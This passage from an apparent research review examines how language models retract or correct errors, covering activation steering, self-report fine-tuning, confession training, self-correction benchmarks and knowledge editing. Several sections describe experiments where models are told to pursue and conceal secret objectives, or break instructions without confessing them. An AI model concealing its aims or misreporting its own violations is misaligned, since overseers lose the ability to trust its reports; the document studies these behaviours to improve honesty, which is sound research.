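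Any large disturbance to a model's activations could change its behaviour, so steering experiments need a control. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies what determines the language a model writes in, compares its steering vector with random vectors of the same length. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses a similar control for a correctness direction. In the retraction experiments, comparing the effects of adding and subtracting the same vector serves as a partial control. If disturbance alone made models retract, adding the vector should have raised recall, as subtracting it did, but adding it nearly eliminated retraction.

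Steering therefore shows that the direction influences retraction, but not that the model normally uses it to decide whether to retract. *The Confidence Manifold* distinguishes between whether a direction has an effect and whether the model needs it, and tests the second by erasing the information about correctness from the activations. Positive steering doesn't erase this information, because it pushes every state towards "correct" without removing the difference between them.

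Strong steering can also work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested vectors that make a model perform a task it would otherwise get wrong. Steering succeeded, but replacing the model's state at the same point with its exact state after a correct prompt had almost no effect. Steering therefore didn't simply restore the model's usual state for that task. The corresponding test for retraction would be to take the state from an answer that the model retracts and insert it, without amplification, into one that it keeps.

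### Two routes from the steered state to the output

Steering at a single token can affect the rest of the response in two ways. The model computes the next token directly from the steered state, and it can also use that state when it produces later tokens.

Yang and Jia measured the first route with the *stop rate*, the share of examples in which the model puts a full stop or ends its response immediately after the name. For Llama on WIKIDATA, the stop rate was 74.1% without steering, 0.2% with negative steering and 98.7% with positive steering. When the model continues, it often adds details such as a birthplace, which may conflict with the request.

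Stopping after the name can't fully explain steering's effect on recall, though. Under negative steering on WIKIDATA, Qwen's recall rose from 11% to 84% even though it stopped after the name slightly more often (2.7%, up from 0.3%). Steering also changed Llama's recall in both directions when Yang and Jia added "is" after the name to keep it from stopping.

The second route runs through *attention*, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Each attention *head* (a unit that does this independently of the others) gives every earlier token *j* a weight *a*ⱼ, which determines how much that token counts, and a value vector *u*ⱼ, which holds the information the head takes from it. The head's output is the weighted sum

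*o* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*u*ⱼ.

Steering could therefore make the model attend more to the name, or change the information the model gets from it.

Both changes occurred. Negative steering raised the average attention from the last token of the answer to the answer itself by 0.03 to 0.04 in all three models, and positive steering lowered it by about 0.01 or less. Yang and Jia tested which change mattered by *patching*, which means copying one component from a steered run into an unsteered one and leaving the rest unchanged. The table shows Llama's recall with "is" added.

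| Copied from the steered run | WIKIDATA, negative | WIKIDATA, positive | CELEBRITY, negative | CELEBRITY, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.4% | 57.4% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Attention weights | 59.4% | 56.9% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| Attention values | 97.8% | 33.1% | 55.7% | 8.5% |
| Everything (full steering) | 97.2% | 32.1% | 82.3% | 7.3% |

Copying the values reproduced nearly all of the effect on WIKIDATA and more than half of it on CELEBRITY, while copying the attention weights did very little. The comparison favours the values, because Yang and Jia copied them at every layer but copied the weights of only 48 heads. However, these were the heads whose attention to the answer had changed most, so their weights were the most likely to matter. In Qwen, copying the weights also made no real difference, whereas copying the values raised recall on WIKIDATA from 10% to 90%.

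This suggests that steering changes how the model represents the answer, not only which word comes next. Such a change is closer to the idea of a belief than a mere preference for "but" after the name would be. However, the value vectors could also store a general inclination to object, which would then affect later words.

When Llama was free to stop, copying the values raised recall on WIKIDATA only from 26% to 54%, against 93% for full steering, so the immediate choice of the next token accounts for much of the effect in normal use. In OLMo, that choice seems to account for most of the effect. Yang and Jia had to raise OLMo's steering strength from 1.5 to 5.0 before steering had an effect with "is" added. At that strength, the values alone raised recall on WIKIDATA to 98%, while full steering reached only 58%. They suggest that OLMo behaves differently because of differences in training,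 but it is odd that a partial intervention works better than the full one. Perhaps steering this strongly also disrupts whatever turns the changed representation into a retraction.

### How far the steering direction transfers

The steering vector worked on both datasets, although it came from unrelated trivia and science questions. CELEBRITY is the stricter test because Yang and Jia tuned the layers and strengths on WIKIDATA.

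*Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) argues that difference-in-means steering can be ineffective on activations unlike those used to build the vector, and that increasing the steering strength to compensate can damage unrelated abilities. The belief vector was at least effective on such activations.

Yang and Jia compared the belief vector with two vectors built from the WIKIDATA training questions. One was the difference between answers that Llama retracted and answers that it kept, and the other was the difference between right and wrong answers. On CELEBRITY, recall was 66.3% with the first, 55.7% with the second and 76.8% with the belief vector. Yang and Jia conclude that the WIKIDATA vectors generalise poorly.

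Those recall figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the WIKIDATA correctness and retraction vectors were also less effective than the belief vector on WIKIDATA itself. Between WIKIDATA and CELEBRITY, recall fell by 16 percentage points with the belief vector (from 92.7%), by 23 with the correctness vector (from 79.0%) and by 7 with the retraction vector (from 73.2%). By this measure, the retraction vector transferred best.

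Another defect, however, is that steering with this vector amplified a quirk of wording. About 57% of the retractions it produced on the WIKIDATA test questions had the form "Hillary Clinton's friend", compared with 18% of the retracted answers used to build it. The vector therefore partly encodes which token comes next. Yang and Jia suggest that they had too few retracted answers to get a representative average.

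Recall also doesn't measure how steering affects right answers, but the false retraction rate can again be calculated from the other figures. Llama's CELEBRITY test set has 826 answers, and the reported recalls all correspond to whole numbers out of 413, so the set must contain 413 wrong answers and 413 right ones. Under negative belief steering, Llama's recall of 0.7676 means that it retracted 317 wrong answers. Its precision of 0.4803 means that it made 660 retractions in total. The other 343 were of right answers, which is 83% of the right answers in the set.

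The same calculation for each vector gives the following results for Llama on CELEBRITY. Yang and Jia do not report any of them in this form.

| Steering | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 (14.8%) | 18 (4.4%) | 0.66 |
| Belief vector, subtracted | 317 (76.8%) | 343 (83.1%) | −0.23 |
| WIKIDATA retraction vector, added | 274 (66.3%) | 212 (51.3%) | 0.39 |
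| WIKIDATA correctness vector, subtracted | 230 (55.7%) | 173 (41.9%) | 0.35 |

With the belief vector, Llama retracted right answers slightly more often than wrong ones. With the WIKIDATA vectors, it distinguished the two somewhat better, but still worse than without steering. The WIKIDATA vectors may only look better because their steering was weaker, since strong enough steering in any direction that promotes retraction would make the model retract everything. A fair comparison would adjust the strengths until each vector produced the same false retraction rate.

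The belief vector had a similar effect in the other tests. On WIKIDATA, it made Llama retract about 87% of its right answers, Qwen 82% and OLMo 70%. The high precision of Qwen and OLMo on CELEBRITY again reflects their unbalanced test sets. Retracting at random would have given Qwen a precision of 87.6%, more than the 85.5% it achieved, and it retracted about 84% of its few right answers.

Steering therefore transfers as a push towards retracting, not as an ability to pick out errors. The formula makes this unsurprising. A linear probe scores an activation by computing *w*·*h* + *b*, where *w* is its list of weights and *b* a constant. After negative steering, the score is

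*w*·(*h* − α*v*) + *b* = (*w*·*h* + *b*) − α*w*·*v*.

The last term is the same for every answer, so steering lowers all the scores equally and leaves their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. This is exact only at the first steered layer, because later layers transform the activations in more complicated ways. Even so, steering gives the model no information about which of its answers are wrong. In signal detection theory, steering mostly moves the criterion, as Dong and colleagues found for tool use. For Llama on WIKIDATA, the criterion went from 1.28 to −1.29, and *d′* fell from 1.26 to 0.33.

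One result doesn't fit this pattern. When Llama had to continue after "is" on WIKIDATA, positive steering cut its retractions of wrong answers from 345 to 193, but cut those of right answers from 73 to 3. Llama therefore separated wrong answers from right ones better, with *d′* rising from 1.35 to about 2.1, although the second value depends heavily on the three right answers it still retracted. There was no similar improvement on CELEBRITY.

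This is consistent with Yang and Jia's causal claim. They used steering to test whether belief drives retraction regardless of whether the answer is true, and a model that believes a right answer is wrong should retract it. But the vector makes a model say "that's wrong" about almost any name on two different sets of questions, so no knowledge of when to retract has generalised from one set to the other.

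Knowledge of which answers are right has to come from somewhere else. Hu's *One Axis, No Brake* makes a related point about systems in which several models correct each other's answers. A revision does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so blocking harmful revisions requires knowing which answers were right. In a further experiment, Yang and Jia got this information from their separate correctness probe, which was 81.9% accurate. They applied negative steering only when the probe classed an answer as wrong, and positive steering when it classed the answer as right. On WIKIDATA, recall was 74% and precision was 81%, which implies a false retraction rate of about 18%.

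The probe explains nearly all of that result, because it identifies the errors and steering only makes Llama's retractions follow the probe's classifications. If the probe misjudges right and wrong answers equally often, and steering works as well as it did before, Llama should retract about 76% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones, which is close to what it did. Yang and Jia trained the probe on WIKIDATA answers, so this result doesn't show that combining the probe with steering would work on other questions.

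### A test on mathematical reasoning

Yang and Jia also tried belief steering on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. In one problem, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The correct answer is 160 minutes, made up of 40 before the restart, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download. Without steering, Llama's solution wrongly includes only the remaining 60% of the download after the restart.

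They collected 188 problems that Llama had got wrong with greedy decoding and asked GPT-4.1 to mark the first incorrect token in each solution. They then steered layers 0 to 18 at that token and the nine before it, using the vector from the trivia and science questions. On the problem about Carla's download, the negatively steered model still wrote "60%" but continued with "but Carla has to restart the download from the beginning" and solved the problem.

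With negative steering, Llama reached the right final answer on 37.8% of the problems. Its score without steering was zero only because Yang and Jia had selected problems it got wrong. Changing the solutions therefore could not lower the score, and even a random disturbance would make some of the answers right.

Positive steering is a fairer baseline for estimating the benefit of negative steering. It should make the model more satisfied with its error, yet Llama still solved 33 of the 188 problems (17.6%) with it. With negative steering, Llama solved 71, about 20 percentage points more, and chance is unlikely to produce a gap that large. Yang and Jia also put the improvement at around 20%.

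Even 17.6% may be the wrong baseline. If positive steering discourages corrections, the model might have solved more problems under a disturbance without that effect, and the benefit would then be smaller than 20 points. Steering with random vectors of the same length, like those in *Steering the Language Axis*, would show whether this is the case.

The test also leaves out the cases in which steering would do harm. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steers models on reasoning problems and counts both the wrong answers that steering corrects and the right answers it spoils. Yang and Jia's 188 problems include no right solutions, so they can't be used to measure how often steering spoils one. The same vector made Llama retract more than four fifths of its right answers on both WIKIDATA and CELEBRITY, so it could well make the model abandon correct steps in a calculation too.

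GPT-4.1 had already found the error in every solution, so Llama didn't have to. The experiment is good evidence that a steering direction derived from trivia can get a model to reconsider usefully in a very different task, provided that something else identifies when to apply it.

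## Whether trained retraction carries over to other questions

Yang and Jia's two sets of questions both ask for the name of a person, so training a model to retract on one set and testing it on the other would be a narrow test of transfer. Other researchers have tested transfer between much less similar tasks, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, training on short trivia dialogues led a model to admit to secret instructions after tasks of up to 150 turns. In another, models that had learned to correct planted mistakes in multiplication often failed to correct naturally occurring ones in the same kind of problem.

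The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a model needs two things to retract an error, and an experiment can test one without the other. The first is the *ability to detect* the error, meaning that something inside the model distinguishes the wrong answer from a right one. The second is the *willingness to admit* it, which here means only that the model tends to state what it has detected.

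### Admitting what the prompt already contains

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested a method they call *self-report fine-tuning*. They used GPT-4.1 to write 385 high-school questions in 12 subjects, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each question appears in two of the 770 training dialogues. For example, when asked what the death of cells through injury or disease is called, the model correctly answers "necrosis" in one dialogue and incorrectly answers "apoptosis" in the other. In both dialogues, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model truthfully says yes or no.

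The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the model's turns, so it learned to give false answers as well as to admit them. They did this because they wanted the model to admit errors it would make itself. On 400 new questions of the same kind, the fine-tuned model answered falsely 39% of the time. When the researchers supplied an answer, right or wrong, and asked the model about it, its report was accurate in 96% of cases.

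The model could already admit factual errors before this training, so that score isn't evidence that it had learned to. Fine-tuning on the false answers without the admissions lowered the accuracy of its reports from 99% to 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The main effect of including the admissions seems to have been to prevent this drop.

The main test differed much more from the training data. It used four tasks in which the model talked with a user or operated software tools over 20 to 150 turns. Li and colleagues used the system prompt (instructions given to the model before the conversation starts) to give the model an objective besides the user's task and tell it to keep that objective secret. After the task, they asked it a multiple-choice question about whether it had a secret objective. They ran each task 20 times with the secret objective and 20 times without it, and asked the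 question ten times per run.

They scored the answers with *F1*, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret objective, so its recall and F1 were both 0. The fine-tuned model had an F1 of 0.98. It falsely admitted to a secret objective in only 0–1% of the trials where it had none, so it had not simply learned to say yes to accusations. Its F1 and false admission rate together imply a recall of about 96% or 97%.

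But the secret instruction was in the model's prompt, word for word, while it answered the question, so it had no hidden error to detect. It also admitted to the aim whether or not it had achieved it, so its admissions depended on the instruction rather than on what it had done. In a further test, the original GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks and the fine-tuned model only answered the questions afterwards, so it had no actions of its own to confess. F1 was still 0.90.

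The experiment is therefore strong evidence that willingness to admit can transfer to very different questions, but it provides almost no evidence about detection. Clinton's birthplace is a harder case because the model has to recall it from its weights. Li and colleagues raise a similar limitation. If a model acquires an aim through training but can't put it into words, self-report fine-tuning might not reveal it.

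Transfer also depended on the question asked. The researchers tried two questions on each of four topics. F1 was 0.98 and 0.96 for secret objectives, 0.89 and 0.81 for compliance with the rules, and 0.84 for both questions about honesty and transparency, but only 0.32 and 0.55 for questions about harm. The original model never scored above 0.13. Some of the undisclosed aims were not obviously harmful, which partly explains the low scores on the harm questions. The researchers also suspect that earlier training makes models reluctant to describe themselves as harmful.

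Getting the model to describe its aim was harder than getting it to admit having one. The researchers divided each aim into three details and counted a detail as disclosed if it came up in at least half of the ten repetitions. The fine-tuned model disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model disclosed none. Starting with an open question instead of a multiple-choice one led to more denials.

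Sometimes only the wording transferred. In three randomly chosen transcripts from one task, the researchers asked whether there were other details to the objective, and each time the model replied, "Yes, my last reply was accurate." That sentence comes from the training data and doesn't answer the question.

### What the transfer depended on

Li and colleagues varied the training data to find out why the admissions carried over. One variant kept the false answers in the dialogues but trained the model only on the admissions that followed. The admission rate fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model disclosed no details on any of them. Adding an instruction to answer falsely, which made the false answers more like the model's own, restored part of the effect. Training a model to admit errors that somebody else put into the conversation therefore seems to have a much weaker effect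 than training it to admit its own.

Another variant separated the truth from what the model believes by using expert-level questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in ten out of ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Training the model to correctly call these answers false mostly eliminated the transfer. Training it to call them true, and to call the correct answers false, restored most of it. The model appears to carry over a tendency to report what it believes, even where the belief is mistaken.

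If trainers use an answer key to decide which answers a model should retract, they will sometimes train it to disown something it believes, which may teach it to say what the trainers want rather than what its own knowledge supports. Yang and Jia's filter excludes the clearest cases, because it keeps only errors that the model contradicts elsewhere. But they argue that the model momentarily believes those errors. In the expert-level questions, the model's momentary belief and its settled knowledge probably agreed, so the experiment can't show which of the two a retraction has to match.

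The system prompt used during training also affected disclosure. When it told the model to acknowledge its factual mistakes, the model later disclosed no details on two of the four tasks. Because the prompt already instructed the model to make these admissions, training put less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. A system prompt describing an assistant that values honesty above all else increased disclosure on two of the four tasks.

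Another possible explanation for the transfer is that training made the model less obedient to system prompts. To admit its aim, the model had to disobey an instruction in the system prompt. On 247 other conflicts between a system prompt and a user, none involving deception, the fine-tuned model obeyed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Training on false answers caused this decline. A variant trained without false answers obeyed the system prompt more often and lost most of the transfer, which is consistent with this explanation.

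Disobedience is unlikely to explain all of the transfer, though. When Li and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the admissions and left the false answers unchanged, the transfer weakened. This should have made no difference if only learning to give false answers mattered. They recommend testing the method on tasks where an honest admission doesn't break any instruction.

### Confessions on request

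A system that asks for the admission itself avoids part of this problem. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes such a system, which the company built with a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model. After the model answers a user, a system message asks for a separate report called a *confession*. The report lists the instructions the answer should have followed, records whether it followed them, and notes anything uncertain.

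The model was trained with reinforcement learning, which gives each output the model produces a score, called the reward, and makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. The model therefore loses no reward by admitting that it broke an instruction.

In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labels its first sentence "(12)", although it has 11 words. In its confession, the model reports that it did not meet the requirement and that the first sentence does not appear to have 12 words. The model can check this answer by counting, so an accurate confession requires little more than counting the words and reporting the result.

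OpenAI tested the model on several kinds of task outside its training data, all designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing it in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model broke its instructions. The share of violations left unreported would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half the cases, and 44% if it did so in a tenth of them. The 4.4% figure also excludes false confessions, in which a model reports a violation it didn't commit.

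OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or to the model's failure to detect its own mistake. On this account, training had taught the model to confess, and it mostly failed to do so when it hadn't detected a mistake. This is the company's own assessment of a method it calls a proof of concept, but it is consistent with the idea that rewarding honesty can't give a model information it lacks.

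### Starting a correction without being asked

Retraction in Yang and Jia's sense is unprompted, which neither of these methods tests. *Self-Correction Bench* comes closer. It measures whether a model goes on to correct an error in its own answer, and compares this with how well it corrects the same error when a user makes it. For example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the answer "3" appears either in the model's turn or in the user's. The *self-correction blind spot* is

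1 − *A*(model) / *A*(user),

where *A*(model) is the share of cases in which the model reaches the right final answer after an error in its own turn, and *A*(user) is the share after the same error in the user's turn. A blind spot of 0 means that it makes no difference whose error it is, and 1 means that the model never recovers from errors in its own turn. The average over 14 models was 64.5%.

The comparison isolates willingness. If a model corrects "3" for a user but leaves the same error in its own turn, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

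To reduce the blind spot, the researcher fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 5,306 chains of reasoning that contain errors and corrections. Almost all were non-mathematical, because a length limit had removed most of the mathematical ones. The test used trivial questions, school mathematics problems with planted errors, and harder mathematics problems with genuine errors from model-written solutions. It therefore differed from the training data in both topic and kind of error.

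| Test set | Right after user's error, before and after training | Right after model's error, before and after training | Blind spot, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 79.7%, 67.8% | 13.6%, 61.9% | 82.9%, 8.8% |
| School mathematics (1,313) | 65.2%, 55.6% | 1.9%, 36.3% | 97.1%, 34.7% |
| Harder mathematics (448) | 18.1%, 29.5% | 2.0%, 23.2% | 88.9%, 21.2% |

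Averaged over the three sets, the blind spot shrank by 76%. The blind spot is a ratio, and part of its reduction on the first two sets came from the model getting worse at correcting users. If that ability had stayed the same, the blind spot would have fallen to about 22% on the trivial questions and 44% on school mathematics. Even so, recovery from errors in the model's own turn rose from 1.9% to 36.3% on school mathematics, a large effect for so little training on a different subject.

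A control run that used the same data without the error-correction content reduced the blind spot by less, so *Self-Correction Bench* attributes a large share of the effect to that content. The control was imperfect because the remaining solutions still went through multiple-choice options and ruled out the wrong ones, which is similar to making an error and correcting it.

Other results suggest that the training mostly activated an ability the model already had. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3% across models without this training. It also helped to steer the model's state after an error in its own turn towards the state it usually has after a user's error. On school mathematics, this raised Llama's recovery rate from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

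The blind spot measures only this kind of activation, and a model with a low score can still lack ability. DeepSeek trained another 8B model, also based on Llama 3.1, on about 600,000 chains of reasoning. Its blind spot was 77% smaller than the untrained Llama's, which was hardly better than the result for the model trained on 5,306. But on the harder mathematics problems, it recovered from 48.9% of the errors in its own turn, against 23.2% for the other model.

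These were all errors that somebody had placed in the model's turn. Errors that models had made themselves were much harder to fix. *Self-Correction Bench* took errors that several untrained models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as a user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Making a model more willing to correct itself might fix that small share, but it can't be expected to fix many of the rest.

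The benchmark requires a correct final answer, so a model can't do well just by declaring everything wrong. But every test item contains an error, so the results can't show how often the fine-tuned model, or an untrained model with "Wait" added, would abandon a correct answer.

### Natural errors and planted ones

Wu and colleagues tested whether training on planted errors helps with natural ones when everything else stays the same. They used three small models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The models had to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, writing out their solutions step by step.

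In the training data, 80% of the solutions had no errors. The others had between one and four planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. One solution gives 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252, then acknowledges the mistake and corrects the sum to 96,252. Wu and colleagues trained the models on the acknowledgement and the correction but not on the wrong step, to avoid teaching them to make errors.

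The planted errors were modelled on errors that similar models had made. A check on multiplication compared 100 natural errors from each model with 10,000 planted errors generated for the same step. At least 95% of the natural errors appeared among the planted ones, digit for digit.

For the test, they cut off a solution right after its first error and let the trained model continue. They counted an error as noticed if the model's next step was the admission, and as corrected if the step after that was right. The natural errors came from a second version of each model, trained only on error-free solutions, rather than from the tested model itself.

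| Model and task | Measure | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, multiplication | Noticed | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected | 99% | 40% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Noticed | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, Sudoku | Noticed | 94% | 8% |

The training also improved the final answers only a little. On multiplication, accuracy rose by less than five percentage points. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

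A model can correct a planted 106,252 but not a natural one, probably because natural errors are not spread evenly over the steps. A planted error often falls on a sum that the model would have got right, so the model's own calculation gives a different number. A natural error falls where the model's calculation goes wrong, and the model may make the same mistake again when it checks the step. The same wrong number can therefore be nearly impossible to detect in one problem even if it is easy to detect in another.

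That can't explain everything, because Qwen noticed even fewer natural errors in Sudoku than in multiplication. Wu and colleagues chose Sudoku because checking a move, which only requires looking for a repeated number or another broken rule, is much easier than finding one. They conclude that the main problem is the mismatch between planted and natural errors. The models may have learned to recognise signs that an error was planted, much as the network trained on stars and moons learned their positions.

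The models sometimes repeated a mistake straight after admitting it, but how often is unclear. Wu and colleagues write that Qwen repeated 25% of the natural multiplication errors it failed to correct, but also that a model almost always repeated an error it noticed but did not correct. These statements are hard to reconcile, because Qwen noticed 78% of the errors and corrected 40%, so errors it noticed but did not correct make up nearly two thirds of its failures. Either way, a model can say that a step is wrong without being able to produce a better one.

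That would be good enough for retraction, and by that standard Qwen's 78% on natural multiplication errors looks like respectable transfer. However, Qwen's false-alarm rate is unknown, because Wu and colleagues did not count needless admissions of error when the next step was right.

### Whose errors the training uses

Wu and colleagues argue that the multiplication and Sudoku results help explain why reinforcement learning has worked better than supervised fine-tuning for self-correction. A model trained with reinforcement learning learns from its own outputs, so its training errors resemble the ones it will make later. They cite earlier research that also found a mismatch between training errors and a model's own errors, on harder mathematics. However, their experiments include no model trained with reinforcement learning, so the results are evidence against training on planted errors but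 do not compare the two methods.

Supervised fine-tuning has also produced some of the better results. The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* had already concluded that large-scale fine-tuning enables self-correction, while feedback from prompted models had worked only on tasks unusually suited to it. Supervised fine-tuning was used to train DeepSeek's 8B model on chains of reasoning and GPT-4.1, whose admissions carried over widely, on 770 dialogues.

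It seems to matter more whether the model trains on errors that it is itself inclined to make. Self-report fine-tuning lost most of its effect when the model no longer trained on the false answers, and the multiplication and Sudoku training left out the wrong steps from the start. Including them might have helped, but the cases differ because GPT-4.1 knew the answers to its high-school questions and could already detect the errors it was trained on. Training a small model to say "I made a mistake" would not teach it to do a calculation that it can't do. Including the wrong steps would also teach the model to make them, just as training on false answers led GPT-4.1 to answer 39% of new questions falsely.

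Detection in Yang and Jia's setting should be easier than in multiplication, because the model knows the relevant facts. But the model still has to retrieve them, so detection should be harder than it was for GPT-4.1, which had an instruction in its prompt.

A model that corrects itself more readily may also give up more right answers. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2025) separates self-correction into *confidence*, which is keeping right answers, and *critique*, which is turning wrong answers into right ones. When the researchers changed a model's self-correction with prompts or worked examples, improving one could make the other worse. Changing the format of the supervised fine-tuning data gave better results on both than ordinary fine-tuning. So training can do more than make a model object more readily, as Dong and colleagues also found for tool use.

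## Whether a corrected fact carries over to rephrasings and related facts

Training a model to retract can't help with an error the model can't recognise, such as a false birthplace it has stored for someone. Fixing that error means changing the stored fact. The correction might consist of a single question with a new answer, and it is unclear how much else would change with it.

### What should follow from a corrected birthplace

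Suppose a model has stored Melbourne as the birthplace of Guus Hiddink, the football manager mentioned earlier. Trainers correct this to Varsseveld, the Dutch town where he was born. A model that had fully learned the correction would answer as follows.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Hiddink born? (the correction itself) | Melbourne | Varsseveld |
| What is Hiddink's birthplace? (rephrased) | Melbourne | Varsseveld |
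| Which football manager was born in Varsseveld? (reversed) | A wrong name or none | Hiddink |
| In which country was Hiddink born? | Australia | The Netherlands |
| What is the capital of the country where Hiddink was born? (two steps) | Canberra | Amsterdam |
| What is Hiddink's profession? | Football manager | Football manager |
| Which team did Hiddink manage at the 2006 World Cup? | Australia | Australia |
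| Where was Cate Blanchett born? | Melbourne | Melbourne |

The last three answers should stay the same. The World Cup question is the hardest of them, because a model that weakened every link between Hiddink and Australia could pass most of the other tests but would get this one wrong.

This table is easy to fill in because the correction is true, so the facts about Hiddink determine every row. But researchers often edit false facts into models, and then it can be unclear what else should change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* gives the example of moving Rome from Italy to France. According to the paper, this should change the country of the Colosseum and the language spoken in Rome. The Colosseum would certainly be in France, but people in Rome might well still speak Italian.

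*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists twelve open problems with the goal of earlier editing research, which was for models to stay logically consistent after an edit. That goal came from the philosophy of belief revision, which studies how a rational agent should update its beliefs. One problem is that people want to be able to make any edit they like, but some edits have many unknown consequences. Another is that some of the claims used in editing research, such as "half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck", are too imprecise to have definite consequences. Replacing a false claim with a precise, true one avoids much of this difficulty, because the right answer to an implied question is whatever is true.

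### How RippleEdits measures the spread

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits. It represents each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Hiddink, place of birth, Varsseveld), and tests only facts within two steps of the edit's subject or object. The paper illustrates its six evaluation criteria with an edit that gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

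| Criterion | What the model should do after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Name Prince as a sibling of Carminowe |
| Compositionality I | Include Carminowe's profession among those of Prince's siblings |
| Compositionality II | Name Carminowe as a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (who is Prince) |
| Subject aliasing | Name Carminowe as a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson |
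| Preservation | Still name Tyka Nelson as a sibling of Prince |
| Relation specificity | Still give the right name for Prince's mother |

In the Hiddink example, the question about his country of birth belongs under compositionality I, because it combines the new birthplace with a fact about that place. The questions about his profession and the World Cup belong under relation specificity. Preservation doesn't apply, since a person has only one birthplace.

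The benchmark has three groups of edits. The "recent" group consists of true facts recently added to Wikidata. Edits in the "random" and "popular" groups replace the correct object with a wrong one of the same type, such as London as the capital of France. The subjects in the popular group come from the most viewed Wikipedia pages, so a model can usually answer correctly about them before the edit.

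Popular edits therefore insert a well-known falsehood into a model whose other knowledge contradicts it. A correction usually fits the model's other knowledge better than the error does. For example, a model that has the wrong birthplace for Hiddink may still know that he is Dutch and grew up in the Netherlands. Corrections might spread more easily than the scores on popular edits suggest, but those scores don't measure this.

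### What the scores show

Edits carry over to rephrased questions fairly well. *MetaKE* (2026) reports applying 2,000 edits from each of two older benchmarks, ZsRE and CounterFact, to Llama 2 13B. AlphaEdit, which alters selected weights while trying to protect existing knowledge, scored 78% and 83% on generalization, which measures answers to reworded questions. MetaKE's own method scored 85% and 93%. These figures come from a single run.

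Corrections carry over less well to related facts than to rephrasings. In 2023, researchers introduced the RippleEdits benchmark and used it to test three editing methods on five models. The methods were good at changing the chosen fact but did poorly on most of the benchmark's six criteria for handling related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best results.

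That ranking still held in August 2026. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compared several methods on RippleEdits, using Qwen2.5 7B. Retrieval, which looks up the new fact and adds it to the prompt, scored 0.44. AlphaEdit scored 0.17, and ROME, an older method that rewrites a fact in a single layer, scored 0.15. Retrieval also scored highest on GPT-J 6B, the other model tested, at 0.40.

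Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, report much higher scores for the same two methods. They applied 839 popular edits, in batches of ten, to three models. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B, including those for their own method, JNO. They group the criteria differently from the original benchmark. Their "RE" score seems to combine the two kinds of compositionality, and their "FF" score seems to correspond to preservation.

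| Measure | ROME | AlphaEdit | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact itself | 96.3% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Logical generalization | 53.8% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| RE (compositionality) | 37.3% | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| Subject aliasing | 58.2% | 62.6% | 73.3% |
| Relation specificity | 36.1% | 55.7% | 72.4% |
| FF (preservation) | 36.1% | 41.4% | 63.8% |

However, these scores don't measure how far an edit spreads by itself. For every edit, the researchers first generated related facts that should change and others that should stay the same, and all the methods edited the related facts too. In the Hiddink example, this would be like teaching the model his country of birth along with the town. That probably explains part of the difference from the August results, although the models and the scoring may also differ. Even with this help, AlphaEdit failed on more than half of the compositional questions.

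The results for facts that should stay the same depend heavily on how many edits a model has received. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) made 100 popular edits one at a time, both in ordinary models and in models that generate text by filling in blanks. Preservation was perfect in every condition, but relation specificity was only 41% to 65% in the ordinary models and 51% to 73% in the models that fill in blanks. These scores include only edits that successfully changed the target fact, so the scores for different conditions come from different sets of edits.

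Putting the new fact in the prompt also has limits. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) gave models new facts that conflicted with what they had stored, then tested them on problems that required several steps of reasoning. Performance fell as the number of conflicting facts grew. Sometimes the models failed to take in the new facts, and sometimes they took them in but still reasoned badly. Some failures on RippleEdits may therefore be reasoning failures that no method of storing the fact would fix.

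### Why a model may know a fact without using it

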